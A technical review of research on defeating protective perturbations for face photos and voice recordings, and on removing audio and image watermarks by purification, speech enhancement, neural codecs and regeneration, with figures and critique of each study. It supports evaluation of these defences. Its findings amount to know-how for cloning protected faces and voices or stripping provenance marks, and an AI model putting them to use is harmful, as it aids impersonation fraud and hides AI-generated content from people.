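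A protector who knows about the restoration model can design a more effective perturbation. Liu and colleagues computed a new perturbation against their own purifier, with changes of up to 16/255. Without the changed training, the average of identity and quality fell from 0.29 to −0.01. The attack harmed CodeFormer alone more than the upscaler alone, so the codebook isn't a reliable barrier to a perturbation designed to change the model's choice of entries. With the changed training, the average fell only from 0.10 to 0.08. These figures should be treated with some caution because the identity score for restoration and upscaling without the changed training was 0.18 before this attack but −0.22 in the table above.

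### Ordinary filters and ordinary handling

*Fragile by Design*, presented by Chen, Zhang and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, includes a test called AntiDB_Purify. The test assumes the most favourable conditions for the protector, who knows both the generator and the training prompt. The copier purifies the photographs and then runs DreamBooth on them.

Besides DiffPure and GrIDPure, the researchers tried combining two traditional image filters that don't use machine learning. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, which smooths skin but leaves edges sharp. A guided filter then restores structure by following the outlines of the input image.

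The portraits came from CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2, but the reported numbers are for one person from VGGFace2, with 30 generated pictures per prompt. A recognition network compared the generated faces with the person's real face. Training on unprotected photographs gave an identity score of 0.69 for the simplest prompt.

| Protection | No purification | Filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
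| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

SimAC and DisDiff refine Anti-DreamBooth. SimAC selects the noise levels at which a perturbation does the most harm, and DisDiff disrupts how the prompt guides the image. Even the filters completely removed both methods' protection.

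The scores cover only pictures in which a detector found a face, so the share of pictures with no detectable face matters too. With a prompt asking for a studio-style portrait, SimAC left no detectable face in any of the 30 pictures. After filtering, 13% had none, the same share as with unprotected photographs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the four methods kept its protection. That is slightly too strong for Anti-DreamBooth, whose score of 0.55 under the filters is still well below 0.69. HF-ADB puts stronger changes into the finest detail to try to make them harder to remove. They found that its noise did tend to persist, but the method offered hardly any protection even before removal was attempted. The table doesn't show how much results vary between people, although the researchers say the pattern held for others.

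Many photographs go through similar processing without anyone intending to purify them. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a website compresses a portrait and a device then shrinks it. They tested eight protections on 100 faces from CelebA-HQ. Four were designed to prevent edits such as adding sunglasses, and four to prevent talking-face generation, which animates a portrait to match a recording. Neither kind of manipulation requires fine-tuning.

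Sun and colleagues compared the output from a protected portrait with the output from the clean one, so a structural similarity near 1 means that the protection has almost no effect. For DF-RAP, which was designed to survive compression on social networks, similarity rose from 0.51 to 0.88 after JPEG compression followed by halving the picture's size. DF-RAP had held up better under compression alone, so adding one ordinary step was enough to defeat it. For Silencer-I, the only one of the eight designed specifically against talking-face generation, similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.70.

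The results varied more than the paper's general conclusion suggests. The score for FaceLock, which uses a face-recognition model to push edits away from the person's identity, rose only from 0.52 to 0.60, so most of its effect on the edited picture remained. FaceShield's score barely changed, but it started at 0.87, so FaceShield had altered the structure of the edits very little. The researchers then built TIP-RSR, a purifier that needs no training. It shrinks or compresses a portrait, then uses existing restoration models to restore the face and the background separately.

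### AntiPure, a perturbation aimed at the purifier

In all but the two adaptive tests, the protector had prepared for the generator, not the purifier. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead attacked the purifier directly in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*.

Optimising a perturbation through purification and fine-tuning together is possible in principle but takes too much memory in practice. Following just five denoising steps took up to 25 GB. AntiPure instead tries to make the purifier damage the picture. Yang and colleagues had considered making the purifier leave the picture unchanged, so that an ordinary protective perturbation would survive. They rejected this because purified copies of one photograph differ from each other far more than the protected photograph differs from the clean one, which leaves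 a protector little fine control over the result.

A purifier is harder to attack than Stable Diffusion. The purifying models work directly on pixels, so they lack the encoder that many protections exploit. Nobody fine-tunes them on the protected photographs, so a perturbation can't corrupt what they have learned. Purification also starts from a low noise level, at which the shape of the face is already settled and only fine texture remains open to attack.

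AntiPure's first kind of guidance works on that texture. At a given noise level, the network's noise estimate implies an estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the clean picture. AntiPure divides this into patches of $s\times s$ pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes each patch as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then increases

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fre}}=\sigma\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\;\frac{4}{s^2}\sum_{m,n=s/2}^{s-1}\mathrm{DCT}(\hat{x}_0)_{m,n}\Big)$$

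The sum averages the finest quarter of the patterns in each patch $P$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Increasing this value makes the purifier add unnatural fine detail. Working in small patches spreads this detail evenly and leaves larger features unchanged, so people notice the perturbation less.

The second kind of guidance exploits the way a diffusion model adjusts its cleaning to the noise level it is given. AntiPure supplies a wrong level, $t_{\text{err}}$, alongside the right one, $t$, and increases

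$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{err}}=-\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t_{\text{err}})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

This expression is largest when the two noise estimates agree. The network behaves almost the same on the resulting picture whatever noise level it receives, so it no longer cleans appropriately at each step. AntiPure combines both kinds of guidance with the ordinary denoising error.

On CelebA-HQ, timestep guidance and frequency guidance protected faces better together than either did alone. Maximising only the denoising error gave an identity score of 0.629 after purification and DreamBooth, where a lower score means better protection. Adding only timestep guidance raised the score to 0.649, and adding only frequency guidance barely changed it, at 0.625. Adding both lowered it to 0.611.

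Yang and colleagues ran the main comparison on 50 people from each of two collections, CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2, with four protected photographs per person and GrIDPure as the purifier. AntiPure had the lowest identity scores, 0.611 on CelebA-HQ and 0.548 on VGGFace2, compared with 0.642 and 0.592 for the best of four older protections in each collection. The reduction in likeness was modest, since unprotected CelebA-HQ portraits without purification scored 0.694. The researchers acknowledge that AntiPure may not hide who the person is. They aim to produce speckles and patches of odd texture on the skin that let people recognise a picture as fake.

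This is a much weaker goal than preventing the fake, because the generator still learns the face. The remaining damage is in surface texture, which restoration models are built to repair. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether a copier could clean the finished picture.

They did vary the amount of purification, on CelebA-HQ:

| Purification passes | Identity, Anti-DreamBooth | Identity, AntiPure | FID, Anti-DreamBooth | FID, AntiPure |
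|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.602 | 0.636 | 124.6 | 54.5 |
| 20 | 0.635 | 0.627 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| 30 | 0.647 | 0.608 | 81.2 | 68.8 |
| 40 | 0.639 | 0.599 | 77.3 | 78.2 |

More purification weakens Anti-DreamBooth and strengthens AntiPure, because each pass through the misled purifier can do more damage. A copier can therefore weaken AntiPure's protection by purifying less. After 10 passes, the FID was 54.5, not far from the 37.4 for unprotected portraits. Yang and colleagues describe AntiPure as a complement to protections against fine-tuning, and those protections could cover light purification. But both perturbations would have to share one small allowance for visible change.

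All these results assume white-box access, meaning that the protector knows the purifying model's internals. The paper's "black-box" test changes only the version of Stable Diffusion that the copier fine-tunes, and the purifier is still GrIDPure. AntiPure kept its lead in that test, as expected if the purifier had damaged the photographs before fine-tuning.

It is therefore unclear whether AntiPure would work against another kind of purifier, and there is reason to doubt it, because its signal lies in fine texture, which compression and shrinking discard first. Yang and colleagues attribute its weaker results on CelebA-HQ partly to saving those portraits as compressed JPEG files. In their tests, rotation made little difference, and cropping and enlarging the portraits strengthened the effect, but they didn't try shrinking, filters or face restoration.

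### A change made in the latent space

*Latent Diffusion Unlearning*, from October 2025, describes a method that protects a photograph by regenerating it instead of adding a pattern to its pixels. The method encodes the photograph and runs the diffusion process forwards until the encoding becomes noise. A small network shifts that noise, and a denoiser turns it back into a picture in four steps. The small network is trained to make the picture as hard as possible to personalise while limiting the visible change.

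The number of denoising steps is a compromise between protection and picture quality. With many steps, the denoiser pulls the picture back towards the original and removes the protective change, through the same tendency that makes diffusion models good purifiers. A single step preserves the change but lowers picture quality.

For the main comparison, the researchers purified the photographs with 15 steps of DiffPure and then applied Textual Inversion. On CelebA-HQ, the new method's identity score was 0.58, compared with 0.78 for MetaCloak, the best older method. A detector found no face in 82% of the generated pictures, compared with 56% for MetaCloak. Both the 15-step purification and the use of Textual Inversion favour the protector. In the GrIDPure tests, the purification was much stronger, and Textual Inversion was the fine-tuning method that Anti-DreamBooth disrupted most.

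A second test raised the number of steps to 25, 50, 150 and 250. Personalisation still failed at 150 steps, and the right face returned at around 250. On the usual schedule, 250 steps leave a picture with about 72% of its contrast, under noise more than twice as strong as in the worked example for DiffPure at 100 steps. The purifier then has to invent much of the facial detail, which is a serious drawback for a copier. The evidence consists of example pictures, so it is hard to say how good the recovered likeness was.

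DiffPure wasn't part of the training, so this is a fairer test than AntiPure's. But DiffPure closely resembles the process that made the change, and a change that has already survived one denoiser is more likely to survive another. The other removal methods tested were JPEG compression and Gaussian blur, and the training had included Gaussian blur. GrIDPure, face restoration and upscaling weren't tested.

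### Purifiers with a different design

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested six other protections against a purifier with a different design from the protector's model. The protector computed each perturbation against Stable Diffusion 1.5. The copier used EditorClean, a purifier built on FLUX, an image model that uses a transformer instead of Stable Diffusion's older type of network. EditorClean's training set had about 2,000 ordinary pictures with random noise added and no protected pictures.

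The test covered 2,100 edits of celebrity portraits, objects and animals. PSNR here measures how closely an edit of the purified picture matches the same edit of the clean original. Across the six protections, it ranged from 13.8 to 16.0 without purification, from 16.1 to 16.6 with GrIDPure and from 17.5 to 19.4 with EditorClean. Even clean pictures scored only 22.2 after JPEG compression, so an exact match isn't a realistic standard. JPEG also scored higher than GrIDPure on five of the six protections, though GrIDPure's purified pictures looked closer to the originals.

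The researchers attribute the result mainly to perturbations transferring poorly between models, but their own figures support this only for models that differ substantially. When the copier skipped purification and edited with Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead of 1.5, the protections worked about as well as before, with PSNR between 13.9 and 15.7. Protection apparently still works when the protector is wrong about the generator's version, but not when they are wrong about the kind of purifier.

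## Protected voice recordings and speech purification

Copying a voice takes less material than copying a face. Many current systems can imitate a speaker from a few seconds of speech without fine-tuning, and the results are good enough for fraud. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which scammers impersonated a company's chief financial officer on a call and tricked an employee into transferring 25 million dollars.

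### How AntiFake changes the voice that a cloning system copies

A cloning system first converts the recording into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. An encoder turns short segments of the spectrogram into lists of numbers, then combines these into a single list called the speaker embedding. The encoder is trained to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same person, whatever that person is saying, and dissimilar ones for recordings of different people. The rest of the system generates speech from the embedding and the desired words, which come from text or a recording of someone else.

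A perturbation that moves the embedding therefore changes whose voice comes out. Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023), in *AntiFake*, search for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes a recording $x$ resemble a recording $x_T$ of another speaker. In simplified form, they solve

$$\min_\delta\;\sum_{i=1}^{4} D\big(g_i(x+\delta),\,g_i(x_T)\big)+\text{penalty}(\delta)$$

Each $g_i$ is a different encoder, and $D$ measures the distance between two embeddings. A perturbation that misleads four varied encoders is more likely to mislead an unknown fifth. The penalty is highest at the frequencies people hear best.

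The target is a real speaker because if the embedding moves too far from any natural voice, the cloning system may produce silence or whistling, which would alert the copier. AntiFake offers five possible target voices, and the user rates how different each one sounds from their own. Yu and colleagues reported a protection rate above 95% against five cloning systems, including a commercial one whose internals they couldn't inspect.

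### Purifiers borrowed from speech classification

Fan and colleagues tested what happens when someone cleans a protected recording before cloning the voice. They took five sentences from each of 25 audiobook readers and cloned them with six systems. Of the 750 clones made from unprotected recordings, 739 passed at least one of two speaker-verification programs, which judge whether two recordings come from the same person. The later tests used those 739.

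The study tested AntiFake and two other protections, AttackVC and VoiceGuard. For the latter two, the researchers computed each perturbation against the same system the copier would use and adjusted its strength until fewer than 20% of clones passed. Neither worked against SeedVC, which uses the spectrogram as well as the embedding. AntiFake ran with its default settings. On the two systems whose encoders were not among the four AntiFake used, between 33% and 46% of clones passed without any purification, so protection was much weaker than the original 95% figure.

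No one had yet built a purifier for voice cloning, so Fan and colleagues borrowed some from speech classification. AudioPure adapts DiffPure, the diffusion purifier for images, to sound waves, and WavePurifier works on spectrograms. The table compares them with the researchers' own purifier, PhonePuRe, by the percentage of clones that passed each of the two verification programs.

| Treatment of the protected recording | AntiFake | AttackVC | VoiceGuard |
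|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 / 16.4 | 10.8 / 10.8 | 3.6 / 3.9 |
| WavePurifier | 29.9 / 29.3 | 53.6 / 50.5 | 42.3 / 38.5 |
| AudioPure | 40.1 / 45.1 | 73.4 / 77.7 | 65.6 / 71.2 |
| PhonePuRe | 66.0 / 76.2 | 75.0 / 86.1 | 72.3 / 83.0 |

AudioPure alone defeated most of the protection from AttackVC and VoiceGuard. DualPure, another borrowed purifier, made cloning less successful, lowering the pass rates for recordings protected by AntiFake to 3.7% and 1.1%. It works on a spectrogram with only 32 frequency bands, which is enough to recognise a spoken command, but cloning systems typically use 80 or more.

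The better purifiers had a milder form of the same problem. When Fan and colleagues mapped the embeddings, purified recordings of each speaker formed clusters again, which showed that much of the perturbation was gone. But the clusters of different speakers had moved closer together and away from their original positions. Some of the perturbation remained after a few diffusion steps, but with more steps the model lost the details that distinguish one voice from another and produced similar output for all speakers.

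A classifier tolerates such shifts as long as the recording stays on the correct side of its decision boundary, but a cloning system copies whatever voice the embedding describes. This also makes voices harder to purify than paintings. A painting's style largely survives when an upscaler replaces the fine detail, but a speaker's identity depends partly on the fine structure of the sound. Replacing that structure with plausible detail may make the recording sound like someone else, just as restoring a photo of a face can make it look less like the person.

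A clone can sound natural without sounding like the right person. On an automated naturalness scale from 1 to 5, clones made from WavePurifier's output scored 3.34, close to the 3.42 for clones of unprotected speech. Clones made from AudioPure's output scored only 3.14 but passed verification far more often.

### Repairing the purifier's own damage

PhonePuRe adds a second stage to undo the distortion:

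$$\hat{x}=R\big(P(x'),\,\Lambda\big)$$

The first stage, $P$, is a diffusion purifier like AudioPure, applied to the protected recording $x'$. The second stage, $R$, is another diffusion model, which Fan and colleagues trained to turn purified speech back into the original. They made its training pairs by passing unprotected speech through the first stage. They didn't need protected examples because protected and unprotected recordings have similar embeddings after the first stage, so a correction learned on one kind also works on the other. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) calls a remover "ignorant" if it uses no knowledge of the protection, and "semi-informed" if it can generate its own protected examples, as LightShed does for pictures.

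The guide $\Lambda$ describes the spoken sounds. Fan and colleagues computed an average spectrogram for each phoneme, a basic unit of speech such as "sh". A program matches the transcript to the recording, and the model receives the average spectrograms in the order the sounds are spoken. This guide remains reliable because the protection is designed to disguise the speaker and leaves the words almost intact.

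Phonemes contributed little to PhonePuRe's performance. Across all three protections, the pass rates were 59.7% and 64.6% with the first stage alone, 69.5% and 78.6% with refinement but no phonemes, and 71.1% and 81.8% with the full method. Most of the gain over the first stage therefore came from refinement, which learns to reverse the damage the purifier causes. Refinement without the first stage reached only 35.0% and 37.1%.

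Twenty people also listened to 40 pairs of recordings each and judged whether both came from the same speaker. They found that clones made from PhonePuRe's output sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from protected recordings or other purifiers' output.

PhonePuRe worked somewhat better for men's voices than for women's, with pass rates of 85.6% and 79.6% on the second verification program. Fan and colleagues suggest that women's voices contain more high-frequency sound, which is harder to separate from the perturbation. In a small test on Russian speech, the pass rate was 98.1%, although the refinement model was trained on English. Processing took about 1.4 seconds per second of audio, which would hardly delay someone copying a voice from a short clip.

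### Protection designed with the purifier in mind

Fan and colleagues then gave the protector knowledge of the purifier and recomputed AttackVC's perturbations against one cloning system. Computing an exact gradient through both stages takes too much memory, so they tried two approximations. One runs the purifier but calculates the gradient as if the purifier made no change. Even when the protector averaged over 15 random runs, more than 80% of clones passed the second verification program, compared with 93.5% for ordinary AttackVC perturbations. The other approximation uses the adjoint method on the first stage only, and PhonePuRe again held up better than the older purifiers.

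This is weak evidence that protectors can't adapt. Lee and Kim had shown that adjoint gradients greatly overstated DiffPure's robustness, and the other approximation gives the protector no information about how the purifier responds to a change. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that stronger methods from image research might work if adapted to audio. The size of the problem is a real obstacle, though, because six seconds of speech at a common sampling rate contain 96,000 values, about 30 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture.

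### An everyday denoiser

PhonePuRe was built to defeat protections, but many people already have software that removes background noise from speech. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested one such program, Demucs, on recordings protected by SPEC. SPEC, introduced in *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is designed to work against many cloning systems by computing its perturbation on a stand-in model. The table shows results averaged over the benchmark's 18 main cloning systems.

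| Recording given to the cloning system | Naturalness (1 to 5) | Speaker similarity | Clones that passed verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 4.09 | 0.49 | 86% |
| Protected | 2.62 | 0.22 | 42% |
| Protected, then denoised | 3.78 | 0.29 | 62% |

Denoising restored about four fifths of the lost naturalness but only a quarter of the lost similarity. Jin and colleagues conclude that simple denoising is generally not enough to defeat such protections. That conclusion is fair if the copier wants a faithful imitation, but a verification program only checks whether similarity exceeds a threshold, and a small increase was enough for many clones to pass. With F5-TTS, one of the 18 systems, 94% of clones passed when made from unprotected speech, 27% when made from protected speech and 72% when the protected speech was denoised first.

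Some cloning systems worked nearly as well on protected recordings even without the denoiser. Higgs TTS 3, which the researchers tested in addition to the main 18, had a pass rate of 87% with protected recordings, compared with 96% for unprotected ones. A copier can therefore sometimes defeat a protection by choosing a different cloning system.

Other developers have changed the kind of perturbation to make it harder to remove. *RoVo* (2025) alters a learned representation of the speech, which produces distortions unlike the noise that enhancement models normally learn to remove. *SceneGuard* (2025) adds audible background noise that suits the setting of the recording, on the theory that such noise is harder to separate from speech. However, developers build enhancement models to separate speech from background noise.

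### Speech enhancement and audio watermarks

Developers also hide watermarks in AI-generated speech so that others can trace it. Removing a watermark is easier in one respect than removing the protection from a voice recording, because the result only has to sound good and need not preserve the speaker's embedding. In *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarks on 200 recordings. A commercial speech generator adds one of them, Perth, by default. Before any treatment, detectors found at least 99.5% of the marked recordings at a false-positive rate of 1%.

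The six enhancement models were of three kinds, with two of each. Conventional enhancers learn a fixed mapping from noisy to clean speech. Diffusion-type enhancers generate a new spectrogram guided by the noisy one. Token-based enhancers use a language model to predict a sequence of codes for clean speech, and a decoder turns those codes into sound. CodeFormer reconstructs faces from its codebook in a similar way.

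On marked speech without added noise, the conventional and diffusion-type enhancers left average detection rates between 92.8% and 99.7%. The token-based enhancers almost completely removed every watermark except AlignMark. The researchers then added random noise before enhancement. The next table gives detection rates for the three most robust watermarks at the lower of two noise levels. Where the two enhancers differ, it gives a figure for each.

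| Treatment | Timbre | Perth | AlignMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 98.5% | 86.5% | 99.5% |
| Noise, then conventional enhancer | 91.0% / 86.0% | 54.5% / 87.0% | 73.0% / 99.5% |
| Noise, then diffusion-type enhancer | 19.0% / 37.0% | 4% or less | Mostly survived |
| Noise, then token-based enhancer | 1.5% or less | 1.5% or less | 23.5% / 9.5% |

As with noisy upscaling of paintings, the added noise makes diffusion-type enhancers regenerate parts of the recording that they would otherwise return almost unchanged. These parts include the strong harmonics near which Timbre and Perth place most of their watermark signal. AlignMark uses a watermark with more energy and shapes it to follow the speech, so a diffusion-type enhancer tends to reproduce it along with the voice.

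Token-based enhancers remove more because their codes describe the words and the general sound of the speech and keep little fine detail. Zhong and colleagues note that these enhancers also change the speaker's timbre somewhat. That may not matter to someone hiding the origin of AI-generated speech, but it could be a serious drawback for someone cleaning a protected recording to clone the voice.

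### Neural codecs

Neural codecs compress sound into codes, and a neural network reconstructs the sound from them. They serve the same purpose as MP3 but remove watermarks much more often. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that a detector found the AudioSeal watermark in every recording after MP3 compression. After DAC, a neural codec, it found the watermark in 55.2% to 91.0% of recordings, depending on how much detail the codec kept. After TiCodec, another neural codec, it found the watermark in none. WavMark survived in 96.7% of recordings after MP3 and in none after either neural codec.

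The paper's own watermark, DeltaMark, was still detectable in at least 96.5% of recordings after DAC but in only 6.9% after TiCodec. Its developers had optimised it to survive a third codec, EnCodec, and AudioSeal's developers had also trained with EnCodec. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, AudioSeal survived EnCodec in every recording, while WavMark, SilentCipher and Timbre did not survive it. Training against one codec evidently helps with that codec and sometimes with similar ones. *NeuMark* (2026), which describes a watermark built around the latent space of another codec, reports the same limit. Its watermark generally survived neural codecs better than older watermarks did, but WavTokenizer, which compresses speech extremely heavily, left little room for any watermark.

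## Pixel-level watermarks and removal by regeneration

Neural codecs remove audio watermarks because they re-create a recording without the parts people can't hear. Generative models do much the same to images. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues proved that adding enough noise to a watermarked image and then rebuilding it defeats every possible detector. Most watermarks also disappeared in their experiments, but the proof and the experiments involve very different amounts of noise, so they support each other less than the paper's title suggests.

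### How a picture carries a hidden message

An early method hides a message in the lowest-order bit of each colour value. A change from 200 to 201, for example, is invisible. Rounding the values destroys the message. DwtDctSvd, the default watermark in Stable Diffusion, applies several mathematical transforms to the picture's brightness and stores the message block by block in the results.

Newer schemes train two neural networks together, an encoder $f$ that adds the message and a decoder $g$ that reads it. Gowal and colleagues write the training problem as

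$$\min_{f,g}\;\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x,c))),\,c\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(x,f(x,c)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is the message, $\ell$ penalises wrongly read bits, and $d$ measures how different the marked picture looks from the original $x$. Training applies a random alteration $\tau$, such as compression or cropping, between encoding and decoding. The two networks learn to handle the alterations their developers anticipated, but this training may not help with others.

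Zhao and colleagues tested DwtDctSvd and three learned schemes: RivaGAN, SSL and StegaStamp. RivaGAN trains its encoder against one network that rates image quality and another that is trained to remove the watermark. SSL adjusts the image, much as an adversarial attack would, until the features an existing image network extracts from it encode the message. StegaStamp was designed to put invisible hyperlinks in physical photographs, so its training simulates distortions, including small changes of perspective.

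The threshold of 23 matching bits out of 32 comes from a simple calculation. If the bits read from an unmarked picture behave like fair coin flips, the chance of a false alarm is

$$\frac{1}{2^{32}}\sum_{i=23}^{32}\binom{32}{i}\approx 1.0\%$$

With a threshold like this, detection falls quickly as more bits are misread. If each bit is still read correctly 80% of the time after regeneration, and errors are independent, the detector finds 91% of marked pictures. At 60% per bit, it finds only 12%. Even after complete removal, the detector still flags 1% of pictures, because that is its false positive rate on unmarked ones.

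Gowal and colleagues warn that real bits usually don't behave like fair coins, so the formula can give the wrong false-positive rate. They compare a picture's score with the scores of $n$ unmarked pictures kept aside for the purpose:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high}}{n+1}$$

With $n$ unmarked pictures, the smallest possible value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 of them. The system can also return no answer when the evidence is unclear.

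### The removal theorem

Zhao and colleagues assume that the remover has only marked pictures, doesn't know the watermarking scheme and can't query the detector. The remover adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in $\phi(x_w)$, which is either the pixels or their encoding in a latent space, and then rebuilds the picture.

Two quantities describe the watermark. Its norm $\Delta$ is the Euclidean distance between the marked picture and the original. The Lipschitz factor $L$ limits how large the mark can be after encoding:

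$$\|\phi(x_w)-\phi(x)\|\le L\,\|x_w-x\|$$

If the noise goes directly onto the pixels, $L$ is 1. An encoder that suppresses the mark has a smaller $L$. For example, rounding away the lowest-order bits makes $L$ zero for a message hidden in them.

The theorem says that after regeneration, any detector with false-positive rate $e$ misses at least this share of marked pictures:

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-e)-\frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

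$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The result depends on $L\Delta/\sigma$, the ratio of the encoded mark's total size to the noise in a single value.

| $L\Delta/\sigma$ | Most a detector can find, 1% false positives | Most a detector can find, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% |
| 4 | 95% | 82% |

The proof considers the best case for the detector, in which it has both the clean picture and the marked one and only has to decide which of them produced a given noisy representation. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the direction from the clean representation to the marked one matters. The detector then has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres lie $L\Delta/\sigma$ standard deviations apart, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the best possible test.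 The rebuilding step can't help the detector, because it works only from the noisy representation and can't recover information that the noise has destroyed.

The proof in the appendix divides by $\sigma^2$ in several places where the theorem has $\sigma$. This looks like a slip, because rescaling the noise to a standard deviation of 1 means dividing by $\sigma$, and only dividing by $\sigma$ gives a ratio without units.

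The guarantee depends on random noise. Without it, a rebuilding procedure turns the clean and marked pictures into two fixed results, and a detector that had both for reference could distinguish them perfectly if they differed at all. Zhao and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't strictly cover autoencoders that add their own noise either, because the amount of noise can depend on the picture and so could reveal the mark. Autoencoders still did well in their experiments.

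### How much noise the guarantee needs

The theorem covers every watermark within a given Euclidean distance of the original image, including ones not yet invented. A watermark that is faint at every point can still fall outside that distance, because the distance adds up changes over the whole image.

Take a 512 × 512 colour picture, which has 786,432 colour values. If the marked version has a PSNR of 39.4 decibels, a typical value has changed by about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 3 steps out of 255. The norm is

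$$\Delta = 10^{-39.4/20}\times\sqrt{786{,}432}\approx 9.5$$

Noise added directly to the pixels would also need a standard deviation of 9.5 in every colour value to limit detection to 9% at a false-positive rate of 1%. That is more than nine times the whole range from black to white. Averaging over squares of 95 × 95 pixels would reduce the noise to about a tenth of the range, but would leave only a grid of roughly five by five coloured patches. A diffusion model could generate a convincing picture from that grid, but it would not be the original picture.

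At the milder noise level in the worked example for DiffPure, which leaves a picture recognisable, the ratio for this mark would be about 57 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. For the 9% ceiling to apply, a mark would need a norm of about 0.17, equivalent to changing only about 1,800 of the 786,432 values by a single step each.

The guarantee is even weaker for larger pictures. At a fixed PSNR, doubling a picture's width and height doubles $\Delta$, so the noise must also double to give the same guarantee.

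Zhao and colleagues compare their theory with measurements at a noise level of $1.16\Delta$, taking $L$ as 1. The theorem limits the detection rate to at most 7% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the real detector's rate was even lower. The caption gives the noise only as a multiple of $\Delta$, without units. If $\Delta$ is the pixel norm from the example above, the noise has a standard deviation of 11, and no picture rebuilt from it could match the original closely. Elsewhere, the paper reports rebuilt pictures with a PSNR above 30. So either the two results come from different noise levels or the comparison uses another scale for $\Delta$.

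A latent space could close the gap if the encoder suppressed the mark strongly enough. With the usual pixel scale of −1 to 1, the example mark has a norm of 19, and the DiffPure noise level corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about a third, so $L$ could be at most about 1/57. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns the picture into a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell, which is 48 times fewer values. If the values stayed about the same size, this reduction alone would shrink any norm by a factor of about 7. The encoder would therefore have to suppress the mark about eight times more than it suppresses the picture in general.

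Some encoders may do this for some marks. Zhao and colleagues found that neural encoders substantially weakened all the existing watermarks they examined. But they say in the appendix that a general limit on $L$ for such encoders might be far above 1, because small adversarial perturbations can change an encoding a great deal. A watermark designed like an adversarial perturbation would better resist removal through that encoder, but not removal by adding noise to the pixels. Calculating $L$ for a particular picture requires both the clean and marked versions, so someone who has only the marked one can't check whether the guarantee applies.

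### What the fidelity theorem assumes

A second theorem bounds how far the rebuilt picture is from the unmarked original. It assumes that when the same noise is added to the original, the model can restore it to within a distance $\xi$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The model will then do nearly as well starting from the marked picture, with the same distance $\xi$ but a higher chance of failure.

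The same ratio limits how much the failure rate can rise. If $L\Delta/\sigma$ is 1, a 1% failure rate on clean pictures becomes at most about 9% on marked ones. At a ratio of 4, it could be as high as 95%. The reasoning is the same as for detection. If noise makes the two starting points hard to tell apart, a model can't do much worse on one than on the other.

The theorem does not guarantee that $\xi$ is small. If the noise wipes out nearly everything in the picture, the model will restore the clean and marked versions equally badly, and the theorem will still hold. The guarantee is useful only if some noise level hides the mark but still lets the model restore the picture, and whether such a level exists has to be tested.

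Zhao and colleagues mention one classical noise filter, total-variation denoising, for which a formula limits the error. The average squared error per pixel grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma\;\mathrm{TV}(x)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $\mathrm{TV}(x)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. They say that the error vanishes as pictures get larger. This is true if the noise stays the same. But the noise needed to guarantee removal grows with the square root of $n$ when PSNR is fixed, and $\mathrm{TV}(x)$ grows at least that fast in a picture with sharp edges, so the error doesn't vanish in the case that matters.

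### What the experiments measured

In practice, regeneration works with far less noise. Zhao and colleagues tested it on photographs and AI-generated pictures, and report that it outperformed existing removal methods on all four watermarking schemes. It removed 98% of RivaGAN's watermarks, and the rebuilt pictures had a PSNR above 30 dB. The more effective of two autoencoders removed 99.4% of DwtDctSvd's watermarks.

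The DwtDctSvd result is weak evidence about generative models, because much simpler processing also defeats that watermark. The table gives the share of watermarks still detected in 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated pictures.

| Treatment of pictures marked with DwtDctSvd | Photographs | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 100% | 100% |
| Added random noise | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| JPEG compression | 39.8% | 48.8% |
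| Classical noise filter | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Changed brightness | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Two autoencoders | 0.6% and 1.6% | 0.6% and 2.6% |
| Diffusion model | 1.6% | 9.4% |

RivaGAN is a better test because its marks usually survive ordinary distortions. In the same photographs, its detector found every mark after added noise or blur, 99.8% after a change of brightness and 98.2% after JPEG compression. Regeneration still removed nearly all the marks. As with protective perturbations, noise alone left the hidden pattern readable.

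StegaStamp resisted regeneration better than the other three, but it also changes the picture more visibly. The theorem predicts this tradeoff, since a watermark with a larger $\Delta$ takes more noise to remove.

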